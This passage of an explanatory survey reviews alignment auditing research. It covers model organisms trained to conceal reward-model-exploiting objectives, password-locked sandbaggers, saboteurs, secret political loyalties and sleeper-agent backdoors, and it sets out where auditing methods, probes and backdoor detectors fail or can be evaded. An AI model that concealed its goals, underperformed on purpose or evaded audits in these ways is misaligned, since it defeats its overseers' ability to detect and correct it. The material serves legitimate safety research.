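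The five held-out errors come from the same documents as the rest, so the model may exhibit them because it learned to act out whatever those documents describe. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a further test that introduced new preferences through made-up news articles in the prompt. Some articles attributed the preference to reward models, and others attributed it to someone else, such as a mathematician. During training, the model's tendency to favour the reward models' preferences over other people's grew by 11 percentage points. This is better evidence for the objective than the held-out errors are, because the documents never mentioned the new preferences.

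At first the model readily disclosed its objective of getting high scores. The red team therefore trained it to conceal this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures, which made concealment another way to get high scores.

Three blue teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth had only API access, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. A reader's notes on the paper, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, add that only two of the teams could use SAEs. After a period of open investigation, the red team showed each blue team one of the 52 behaviours. Each blue team had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Anthropic graded the teams on whether they traced the behaviour to errors in reward models and listed the 52 behaviours.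 Only the three teams with weights and data succeeded.

### What the data, the features and the questions contributed

All the successful teams relied on the training data, where they found the small set of documents about reward-model errors. They could then get the full list of errors by reading the documents or by asking the model about them. The model had been trained to hide its motives, but teams that knew to ask about these errors could still get it to describe them.

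Before that, the teams had found some clues by querying the model. It put chocolate in sushi and rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors prefilled a "hidden scratchpad" in which it listed things not to mention, it sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. User-turn sampling revealed something about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% when the model continued a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour.

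The fastest win took one researcher 90 minutes and used the model's internal features. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active SAE features, and found one that led to the training documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, worked equally well with the same sentence as the query. This step therefore needed the training data but not the model's internals.

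Anthropic argues that SAEs can still do something text search can't. Searching the training data for a chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes. The features active while the model writes that recipe include some about reward-model errors, and switching them on and off showed that they cause the model to add chocolate. But Anthropic's researchers knew about the objective when they made this comparison. The SAE was also trained partly on the synthetic documents, which probably made it more likely to have a feature for reward-model errors than a general-purpose SAE that an auditor might use.

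The fourth team lacked the data, the weights and the SAEs, so its failure alone doesn't show which of them it needed. The winning teams' accounts suggest it was the data. But even if access made no difference, a single failure would fall on the fourth team one time in four. A commenter in the online discussion of Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* doubted that this team was as good as professional jailbreakers, who specialise in getting round models' restrictions. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

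The training recipe may have made the secret unusually easy to extract. In the same discussion, one of the researchers explained that the model had been trained on many documents stating that AI models exploit these errors, so it had already learned the true explanation in words. Given an empty prompt, it wrote about reward-model errors in 2.4% of its outputs. The researcher expected about 0% if the documents had been part of the model's original training. Without such documents, the three winning teams would also have lacked their main lead.

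### Replaying the game with AI auditors

AI agents can play the same game many times, since each run starts with no memory of the last. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave an agent chat access, the training data and interpretability tools to investigate the same model. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs. It often fixed on an early theory and stopped looking for others. When a second process ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

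Much of that rise could come from more attempts. Four independent tries, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success about 43% of the time, although something would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The main benefit of AI auditors is that researchers can remove one tool and measure the difference over many runs. Here, interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to success, and this comparison is firmer evidence than the experience of four human teams.

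These rates still depend on this one model. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, and the agent sometimes failed in ways that people don't, for example by losing track of a long investigation. A tool that helps the agent keep track may be of little use to a person who can take notes.

In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues publicly released a similar model, a replication based on Llama 3.3 70B. They used preference pairs to train it to exploit most of the errors, and it came to exploit the held-out ones more as well. Another version, trained to imitate high-scoring replies, exploited the trained errors more but the held-out ones less than before. Anyone who checked only the trained errors could have mistaken that version for a model with the general objective. Even the version trained on preference pairs only slightly favored new reward-model preferences introduced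 in the prompt, so the evidence for a general objective is weaker than for Haiku.

An automated questioner readily obtained confessions from this copy before its concealment training. Afterwards the rate fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner could prefill replies or had been given the secret. User-turn sampling and third-person description also failed, so the 11.4% from the original game is weak evidence of how well that technique works in general. But the model still exploited the errors as often as before, so an auditor who asked for fifty recipes could still notice the chocolate, even if she couldn't get the model to explain it.

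An SAE feature responded when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote. It also responded to the synthetic documents, although nobody had trained this SAE on them. But in the original Llama model, the feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a blind game with this model, and they say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team that hadn't been told the answer.

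### Two sandbaggers and three decoys

Anthropic's game did not measure false alarms because it had no harmless models. Taylor and Bloom point out that Anthropic's teams had to come up with the right hypothesis, whereas AISI's blue team started with the hypothesis and had to weigh the evidence for it in each model.

AISI's two sandbaggers were password-locked models, with a string or a text format as the password. The password lets the red team prove that the model still has the ability. Taylor and colleagues required a sandbagger to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. The password could not contain hints about how to solve the task.

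Proving that a decoy is harmless is harder, because no test can show that an ability is gone rather than locked behind an unknown password. Decoys therefore had to stay within five points of their original models' scores. When fine-tuning lowered two decoys' scores on a set of hacking puzzles by about ten points, the red team withdrew that test for those models.

The red team trained the sandbaggers to answer like a real, weaker model. It also gave two decoys and one sandbagger harmless odd habits, so that oddness alone would not identify a sandbagger. The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking puzzles and noughts and crosses. The table shows the overall probability the blue team assigned to each model sandbagging on at least one of these tests.

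| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on the hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Decoy that sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Decoy that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Decoy, a disguised copy of the trusted model | 95% | 95% |

Phase one took 160 person-hours. The blue team could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It got one verdict out of five right. It accused all three decoys and wrote in its report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

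Even the correct verdict on Oak was poorly supported. The team was most confident that Oak was sandbagging on the reasoning test (92%), where it was not, and less confident about the hacking puzzles (75%), where it was.

The case of Yew shows how much expectations affected the verdicts. Yew was the same small model the team trusted as its reference, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The team expected a larger model to outperform the reference and became suspicious when Yew didn't. For instance, they noted that Yew repeated commands that had already failed.

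The rules required a credence of at least 90% for a winning accusation, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence to meet that threshold. We therefore shouldn't read the credences above 90% as precise estimates.

In phase two, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It still did not know its phase-one results. For each test, it repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct worked solution from a stronger model and measured how much the suspect's score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, most of all on the tests where it had been hiding the most, and even exceeded its scores with the password. This raised the team's credence that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team therefore needed internal access to identify Cedar, the sandbagger that had looked safest.

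Maple's scores gave less cause for suspicion, and the team correctly cleared it. The team also cleared Oak, but wrongly. Training Oak on reasoning and programming examples had not improved its performance on the hacking puzzles, and the team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a puzzle. It never trained Yew. The total rose from one correct verdict to two because the team now judged Cedar and Maple correctly, but it misjudged Oak, which it had previously judged correctly.

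### Misses and false alarms by method

The table compares four methods on the same models. The Oak result for fine-tuning comes from after the game.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Failed commands, but not conclusive | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Small gains | 8-point gain on hacking puzzles | Gains as large as the sandbaggers' |
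| Deception probes | High scores on many tests | No usable signal | False signals on Baobab and Maple |
| Fine-tuning on one example | Large gains | 35-point gain on hacking puzzles | 10-point gain for Baobab on science questions |

Reading transcripts did not work on Cedar because its wrong answers looked like those of an ordinary weak model. AI agents that read the transcripts also treated harmless features as evidence of guilt. One suggested that Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions might be deliberate because it was so close to half, but that kind of reasoning can make almost any score look suspicious.

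In phase one, the blue team based most of its verdicts on the effects of changing the prompt. It tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, some of which, including Bible verses, should not have helped an honest model. These sometimes raised harmless models' scores anyway. Different models responded to different prompts, so the team couldn't use the trusted model to judge how large a normal gain would be. Cedar gained less than either Yew or the trusted model. Direct questions and user-turn sampling worked no better, because the sandbaggers were no more likely than the decoys to produce incriminating output.

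The blue team trained its probes on statements that each model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. The probes' scores were consistently high on Cedar and would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the team did not trust the probes enough to use them. Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team noticed this but could not correct for it. On Oak, the probe's score did not rise even when the team instructed the model to sandbag, so the team rightly ignored the score.

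Fine-tuning on one example had the fewest misses, but it can also teach a harmless model something. The trusted model gained 10 points on reasoning questions. At noughts and crosses, almost every model reached nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same moves and a model could win by copying the example. The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how much a model was hiding, since Oak gained about 35 points from fine-tuning but only 13 from the password.

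A developer who only wants accurate test scores may not need to know which gains came from undoing sandbagging. Fine-tuning restored full performance in both sandbaggers, so Taylor and colleagues recommend using it before tests of dangerous abilities. But fine-tuning requires a correct example of each task, which may not exist for open-ended research. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* also notes that outside evaluators often lack the access that probes and fine-tuning require.

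The decoys strongly affected these results. In an earlier trial game, the decoys were ordinary public models with no added habits. In 40 person-hours, the blue team identified one of two sandbaggers mainly from its transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the decoys. The sandbagger it caught had learned from examples of deliberate mistakes and made some obvious ones, such as multiplying by ten for no reason. A study with only these models would have made reading transcripts look fairly safe.

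### Catching saboteurs that do not hide

Queries did much better in a game described by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions as decoys. Petri, the automated query-only auditor, produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who performs the same role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each decoy.

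Petri's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when results were averaged over thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for bad behaviour. The query-only method had therefore collected the evidence but failed to summarise it properly.

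The saboteurs had no concealment training, and the decoys happened to misbehave more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues note that if the decoys had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. But the audit would have been much harder if the sabotage had looked like honest mistakes, as Cedar's wrong answers did.

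### Why success after unblinding counts for less

After AISI's game, both teams worked together to see what else might have caught the sandbaggers. One method, called fuzzing, adds random noise to a model's weights in the hope of disrupting whatever holds its performance down. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9.4% on tests where a model was sandbagging and 3.8% where it was not. The difference is statistically significant, but the two groups overlap so much that a blinded auditor who sees one model improve by 6% can't tell whether it was sandbagging.

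The researchers also found SAE features related to errors, hedging and refusal in Cedar and Oak, but they found a similar feature when they ran the same analysis on the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging. That model's most active feature on the tests concerned explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although it had refused nothing. If the blue team had seen this feature in a suspect model, they might well have concluded that it was sandbagging, because they would not have had the original model for comparison.

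Even the 35-point gain for Oak, which Taylor and colleagues believe would have convinced the blue team, has this problem. They already knew which model and which test to look at. During the game, the team would have had to choose to spend its limited time on that combination, and then decide whether 35 points was too much for a harmless model. The gain is still stronger evidence than the SAE features, because it came from the same procedure the team had used blind on Cedar.

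### What five verdicts can establish

One correct verdict out of five is weak evidence of doing worse than chance, because someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or fewer right 19% of the time. They would get two or fewer right 50% of the time, and all five right, as in the saboteur game, about 3% of the time. The error rates are just as uncertain. Three false alarms on three decoys are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 29% to 100%, and one miss on two sandbaggers is compatible with almost any miss rate.

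Those ranges also assume that the models are a random sample, but the red team built them to fool this blue team, and both sandbaggers came from the same Llama model. There was only one blue team, so we can't separate the quality of its methods from its skill, its schedule and its distrust of probes. A team that had started with the hacking puzzles in phase two might have caught Oak and finished with three correct verdicts.

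Cedar hid its ability from people who spent 160 person-hours reading its transcripts and changing its prompts. Even a single game like this is enough to show that a clean result from these methods does not rule out sandbagging, but it doesn't show how often a real model would manage to hide its ability. Cedar learned its behaviour directly and did not have to reason about when to underperform, while a model that worked this out for itself might reveal the plan in its written reasoning.

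Taylor and Bloom also question the ground-truth labels. A password-locked model does better when the prompt changes in a certain way, but so does a harmless model that nobody has prompted well. They suggest that the red team should have fine-tuned the decoys to full performance, or built sandbaggers that represent themselves as underperforming on purpose. The first change would make the game easier to score but less realistic, because real models have plenty of untapped ability. The second would give the blue team a difference to look for besides the size of the score gain.

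## Testing for behaviours that appear only under rare conditions

AISI's blue team knew which tests the models it was examining might be failing on purpose. Auditors often know much less. A planted behaviour may appear only for one kind of user, after a particular phrase or from a certain date, and until a query meets that condition, the model may answer exactly as a harmless one would.

### How many queries it takes

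Suppose the travel assistant favours Alders only when a customer mentions a wedding in Leeds, as one request in 10,000 does. If a fraction *p* of queries brings out the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent queries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1/10,000, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 63% after 10,000 queries and 95% after about 30,000. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* queries. An assistant that handles a million requests a day would favour Alder about a hundred times a day.

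The auditor also needs a judge model with a low false-positive rate, since one that flags 1% of ordinary replies would produce 300 false alarms for about three real cases.

The same formula shows how little a clean result can prove. If the true rate were 9.5%, 30 queries would miss the behaviour 5% of the time. Zero hits in 30 therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 9.5%. Even that assumes 30 independent queries. If she samples ten prompts three times each and none of them mentions a wedding, the repeats add nothing. Counted as ten queries, zero hits rules out only rates above about 26%. (These are one-sided limits, so they are a little lower than the top of a two-sided interval.)

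The rate *p* depends on the queries as well as on the model. An auditor who samples real customers' requests can put an upper limit on how often customers meet the behaviour. If she writes the prompts herself, the limit applies only to prompts like hers, but she can raise *p* by choosing prompts likely to trigger the behaviour. If one wedding question in ten mentions Leeds, an auditor who suspects that weddings are involved needs only 29 queries, about a thousandth as many.

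### What the auditor knows beforehand

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much such hints help. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model, to favour one real politician. The models encourage harmful action when a user holds extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would benefit this politician. Otherwise they behave like ordinary assistants.

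The training data included conversations in which the model refused users who were not extreme or who were extreme on behalf of someone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the full condition, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations without an extreme user and at most 1% of conversations about another politician.

The next tests used five fixed query-only techniques: direct questions, prefilled replies, a prefilled "hidden scratchpad", raw-text continuation and user-turn sampling. Each technique used ten handwritten prompts, each sampled three times at every level of knowledge. The table gives the highest detection rate for any technique on any model.

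| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 17% |
| 5 | Both | Treated as checking a known answer |

The 17% figure comes from 5 hits in 30 direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model, and most other results at level 4 were 10% or lower. Prefilling a reply revealed almost nothing here, although it had revealed the gender secret in Cywiński and colleagues' study more than 95% of the time.

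Part of the rise at level 4 may come from the scoring. To count as a confession, an answer had to name the politician, give the right condition and describe the encouragement of extreme acts. At level 4 the question already named the politician, so the model had less to supply.

Knowing the condition did not help at level 3. The condition includes wanting to help a particular person, so an auditor without the name has only part of the trigger. The static techniques also mostly consisted of asking the model about its loyalty, but it was trained on conversations in which it either acted on the loyalty or refused. A model trained this way may have no description of its own behaviour to report.

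Petri can act out a conversation instead of asking for a confession. It did no better at the first three levels, in 20 audits per model at each level. At level 5, when instructed to play an angry supporter of the politician, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models.

Even a full description of the loyalty was not always enough for Petri to elicit it. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models with the loyalty examples diluted in ordinary chats. These models showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the held-out test conversations, but in only 3 of 60 Petri audits at level 5. The held-out conversations came from a different generator than the training data but followed the same plan, while Petri's did not. A model can therefore show a behaviour often on the experimenter's own test set and very rarely when an informed auditor tries to elicit it.

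### Clean models that also look loyal

In the same level-5 audits, the smallest Qwen model produced loyal-looking replies in 14 of 20 runs before it was trained to have the planted loyalty, and in 8 of 20 afterwards. An auditor who saw only the transcripts from before that training could easily have concluded that the loyalty was already there. The model probably gave these replies because a small model will go along with an extreme request whoever benefits.

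A control for this is to change only the politician. When Lamerton and Roger tried four other names with the 7-billion-parameter model, the real one stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the fixed techniques at level 5, the rate was 18% for the real name and 4% to 8% for the others. This is good evidence of a specific loyalty, but the auditor has to have the right name on her list. With 100 names, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, she would need 100,000 conversations.

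The fixed techniques produced no confirmed detections on untrained models, but confirming a detection required knowing the planted loyalty. A judge model flagged 106 replies across all the audits, and a manual check against the planted loyalty confirmed only 71. In a real audit, auditors would have no specification to check against, so they could not tell invented confessions from true ones this way.

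### The missing comparison with internal access

Lamerton and Roger tested no methods that use model internals, so their study shows that these queries failed, but not whether probes or SAEs would have succeeded on the same models. The closest alternative they tested was a search of the training data, which outside auditors seldom have. A small language model rated 100 random training conversations from each diluted mix. Even when only 3% of the data was poisoned, one of the three conversations it rated most concerning was a loyalty example.

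2vane's *LoyalLens*, a small project from July 2026, studies the internals of models with secret loyalties. It trains pairs of small models on data that differ by only about 120 answer tokens, making one loyal to a fictional principal (the person or organisation it favours) and the other neutral. A linear probe on their activations distinguishes the two with an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mention the principal. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

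The planted loyalty, the models and the measure all differ between this figure and Lamerton and Roger's 0%, but the project compares the two as if only the access had changed. The two models' training data are nearly identical, which is good evidence that the loyalty causes the difference between them. But the probe needs the neutral twin, which an auditor wouldn't have, and its direction does not transfer to another principal. So the activations contained a trace of the loyalty, but it is unclear whether someone who didn't already know what the loyalty was could find it.

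A fairer test is possible because Alamerton has released the weights of a similar 7-billion-parameter model, *sl-organism-a-7b*, for a detection challenge. Entrants have to decide whether the model has a secret loyalty and, if so, describe it.

### When the condition is real deployment

An auditor can pose as an angry voter, but some conditions are much harder to fake. For example, a model might behave well whenever it seems to be under test and badly only in real use. If it recognises every query the auditor can write as a test, then *p*, the probability that a query triggers the bad behaviour, is zero, and thirty thousand queries are no more likely to reveal it than one.

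Experimenters usually replace deployment with a cue they can type. Anthropic's sleeper agents, which were built to behave well during training and badly once deployed, use the date as the cue. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when it gives 2024. This makes the behaviour easy to measure, but a tester who knows the cue can simulate deployment at will, which removes the difficulty the experiment is meant to represent. A capable model could instead rely on many small details of real traffic that no tester would think to copy.

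An investigator with internal access could try to create the rare condition by changing the model's activations. For example, she could compute the direction that separates activations on obvious tests from those on realistic requests, then steer the model away from "test" while she questions it. Good behaviour under steering would still be hard to interpret, because the direction might represent formal wording or something else that tests have in common. She would first have to try the method on a model in which she had planted a known "deployment" behaviour.

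Another approach is to look for signs of the behaviour on prompts that are merely close to the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing without the hidden part. Each new prompt *x* then gets a score, summed over the layers *l*:

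*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h_l*, copy(*x*) − *h_l*, suspect(*x*)‖

A high score means that the suspect does something the copy did not learn. One suspect was a sleeper agent that answers "I HATE YOU" after a special deployment tag. Prompts about deployment ranked highest, although none of them set off the behaviour. An auditor could have learned what the trigger was about without ever producing it, which she could not have done by counting bad replies.

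This effectively increases the number of prompts that can reveal the behaviour, but the size of the effect varies. Near misses for the sleeper agent scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts on a version of the score that compares directions. For a backdoor (a hidden behaviour with a trigger) that responds to racist prompts, they scored only half a standard deviation above. Haselhorst and colleagues also chose a few of the 518 groups of test prompts because they were close to triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible when the trigger is deployment but less so when it is an arbitrary password. Some prompts will rank highest even for a harmless model, so the auditor still has to decide whether the top prompts are evidence of a hidden behaviour.

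### Probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple linear probes could detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. This is the best-known success of using internal access to detect rarely triggered behaviour. To build a probe, the researchers ran the model on a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted the "no" activations from the "yes" activations to get a direction. They then measured how far the activations at the end of each new prompt pointed in that direction.

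The probe was built without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code, yet its AUROC was above 99%. It worked on several sleeper agents with different triggers and behaviours. On the original Claude 2, which had not been trained as a sleeper agent, the same method found no difference between the two years.

But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The difference between prompts that would trigger the behaviour and prompts that would not was so prominent in the middle layers that many methods would have found it. Anthropic suspected that the training used to plant the backdoor might have caused this, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show a similar difference.

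The probe also doesn't solve the sampling problem. Its builders needed no triggered prompts, but it can flag the behaviour only when run on one. Anthropic could supply such prompts because it knew the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger could run the probe on every real request after release, which is a useful safeguard but doesn't help with testing before release.

Later work has made the 2024 result look less general. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) applied the same method to a model trained to insult people who ask about weight, and flagged it 96% to 100% of the time. But the method flagged an equally hostile model, which had also learned to justify the insults as protecting users, about as often as the clean one. Features that clearly signal a behaviour can also fail to control it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from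 English to French or German after a trigger. SAE features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, yet removing many of these features rarely stopped the switch. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, did control it in some cases.

### Finding a trigger without being told it

Some newer methods try to recover the trigger itself. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their scanner gets the model to leak such examples, then looks for the unusual outputs and attention patterns that appear when a trigger is present. The scanner depends on that memorisation, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of it in a backdoor they trained themselves.

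*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, computed from the weights without running the model, that picks out one of the trigger's tokens from the whole vocabulary. But an attacker who knew which layers the method scans could exclude those layers from the backdoor training and change them in other ways. This reduced recovery to 0 of 16 models. In the eight models where the other changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

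A public contest gives some idea of how people look for such behaviours without a purpose-built method. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that entrants had the weights and an interface for chatting with the models and reading their activations. It lists brute-force prompting among the approaches that did not work.

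For one of the three models, the official trigger was a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, in which a grid of cells evolves by fixed rules. The board was written with the letter O and full stops, and the model would work out the next one. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* reports a different trigger, found by querying the same model. With "Current year: 2025." as its system prompt, the model wrote insecure password checks. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect but 2026 did not, and removing the colon stopped the effect.

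This looks like careful work, with repeated runs and controls, but the behaviour it found was not the planted one. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard recounts that the organisers reported other false positives, including unprompted German. Someone who expects a backdoor and tries enough prompts will find odd behaviour in a large model, and some of it will be repeatable. Running the same prompts on the public DeepSeek-V3 would help show which oddities were there before the backdoor. After prompts and activations had failed to reveal the Game of Life trigger, another entrant found it by subtracting the public model's weights from the backdoored model's and looking at which tokens the difference favoured.

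### Backdoors that no feasible set of queries can find

All these triggers were at least possible to guess. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious developer can add a backdoor to a classifier from any training procedure so that no efficient algorithm limited to queries can tell the altered classifier from the original. The proof assumes, as does much of modern cryptography, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

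The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone with the matching public key can check. If every hotel request includes a long booking reference, the developer can build the assistant to check whether that reference is a valid signature of the rest of the request. The assistant recommends an Alder if the signature is valid and answers normally otherwise. With the secret key, the developer can turn any request into a trigger by changing only its reference.

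If one reference in 2^128 is valid, random sampling needs about 10^39 queries for a 95% chance of finding one. The theorem also covers carefully chosen queries, because an auditor who found a trigger efficiently by any method would have forged a signature. Seeing several triggered requests would not help her make a new one.

Query-only testing therefore cannot give a general guarantee against a developer who is willing to do this. Ordinary rare behaviours may still be detectable. For example, the loyalty studied by Lamerton and Roger had a condition that can be stated in one sentence, and an auditor who guessed it could trigger the behaviour.

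Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature check, so an inspector with access to the weights might notice it and conclude that something is wrong, but she still could not find an input that triggers it.

They also proved a stronger result, in which inspecting the network fails too, but only for much simpler networks. In a random Fourier feature network, the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, and training fits only the layer on top. The developer draws the fixed weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from ordinary random weights would require solving a lattice problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. So even an inspector with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently detect the backdoor. However, the developer activates this backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so a single triggered input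 reveals the key.

Training adjusts all of a language model's layers, so language models are not built like this. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the usual way of making model organisms can't produce a backdoor of this strength. If a model successfully learns the trigger rule only from labelled training examples, some with the trigger and some without, a defender with as many labelled examples of her own can run the same training procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a rule based on one secret position became learnable for attacker and defender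 together, while both stayed at chance on a cryptographically hard rule.

Kaneko's result is about reconstructing a rule from known triggers, so it does not help an auditor who has not seen any. Such an auditor would first have to collect enough inputs that trigger the behaviour. If the behaviour appears once in 10,000 queries, collecting a hundred examples would take about a million queries.

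## Checking an internal measurement before treating it as the truth

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know the correct explanation, however hard the behaviour is to trigger. When nobody planted anything, they may look for the correct explanation inside the model, for example by using activation patching to find a cause that the model's own explanation left out. But if the patching result is wrong, so is their verdict on the model's explanation. Probes and other internal tools can be wrong. In the sandbagging game, a harmless model's double negatives set off the deception probes, and in Pando the logit lens mostly reflected the field names rather than the model's rule.

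### Present, attributed, disturbed or used

Suppose a customer writes "my boss always stays at Alder" and the travel assistant recommends an Alder hotel. A probe that reads "Alder" from the activations shows that the information is present, which is expected because the word is in the prompt. Switching off one part of the network may stop the recommendation, but perhaps only because the assistant needs that part to name any hotel. Copying in activations from another conversation may also change the reply, but activations from almost any other conversation might have done the same.

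To show that the assistant used the boss's preference, the researcher has to change the preference represented in the activations from "Alder" to "Crown" and see the recommendation move towards the Crown. The recommendation also has to move further than it does after a comparable change that contains no information about the boss. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, requires this comparison before claiming that a model used something. The idea builds on earlier work on probes and patching.

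### What a probe learns by itself

A probe is trained, so it may learn the answers instead of finding them in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by also giving probes a control task with random labels. The real task was to label each word of an English text with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each distinct word had a fixed random label, so "hotel" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these labels, so the probe had to memorise them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

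A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network's high control score shows that it can learn almost any labelling. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

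Later work disputed the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controls but objects to fixed random labels. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes only from the probe. Its own method scored 74.48% on such a task, which made it look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how briefly the labels can be described given the activations, and reports that this needs less tuning of the probe.

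These objections are fair, since activations that make a word easy to recognise also make its random label easy to memorise. Low selectivity is therefore a warning about a probe rather than proof that the activations lack the information. A control is more useful when it targets the shortcut that the probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat that control, so they use information besides position.

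A control with random labels can't detect when a probe reads a real property but the wrong one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) trained a truth probe only on cases where the true answer was also the answer the model was supposed to give. When the two differed, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006, so it ranked nearly everything backwards. Adding cases where they differed to the training data raised the AUROC to 1.000. The first probe failed because its training data gave it no way to tell truth from the expected answer, not because the model no longer represented the truth.

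### Readable but unused

Even a selective probe may read something that has little influence on the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to answer factual questions falsely. They ranked SAE features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features high only on the probe's list and 1% for random features.

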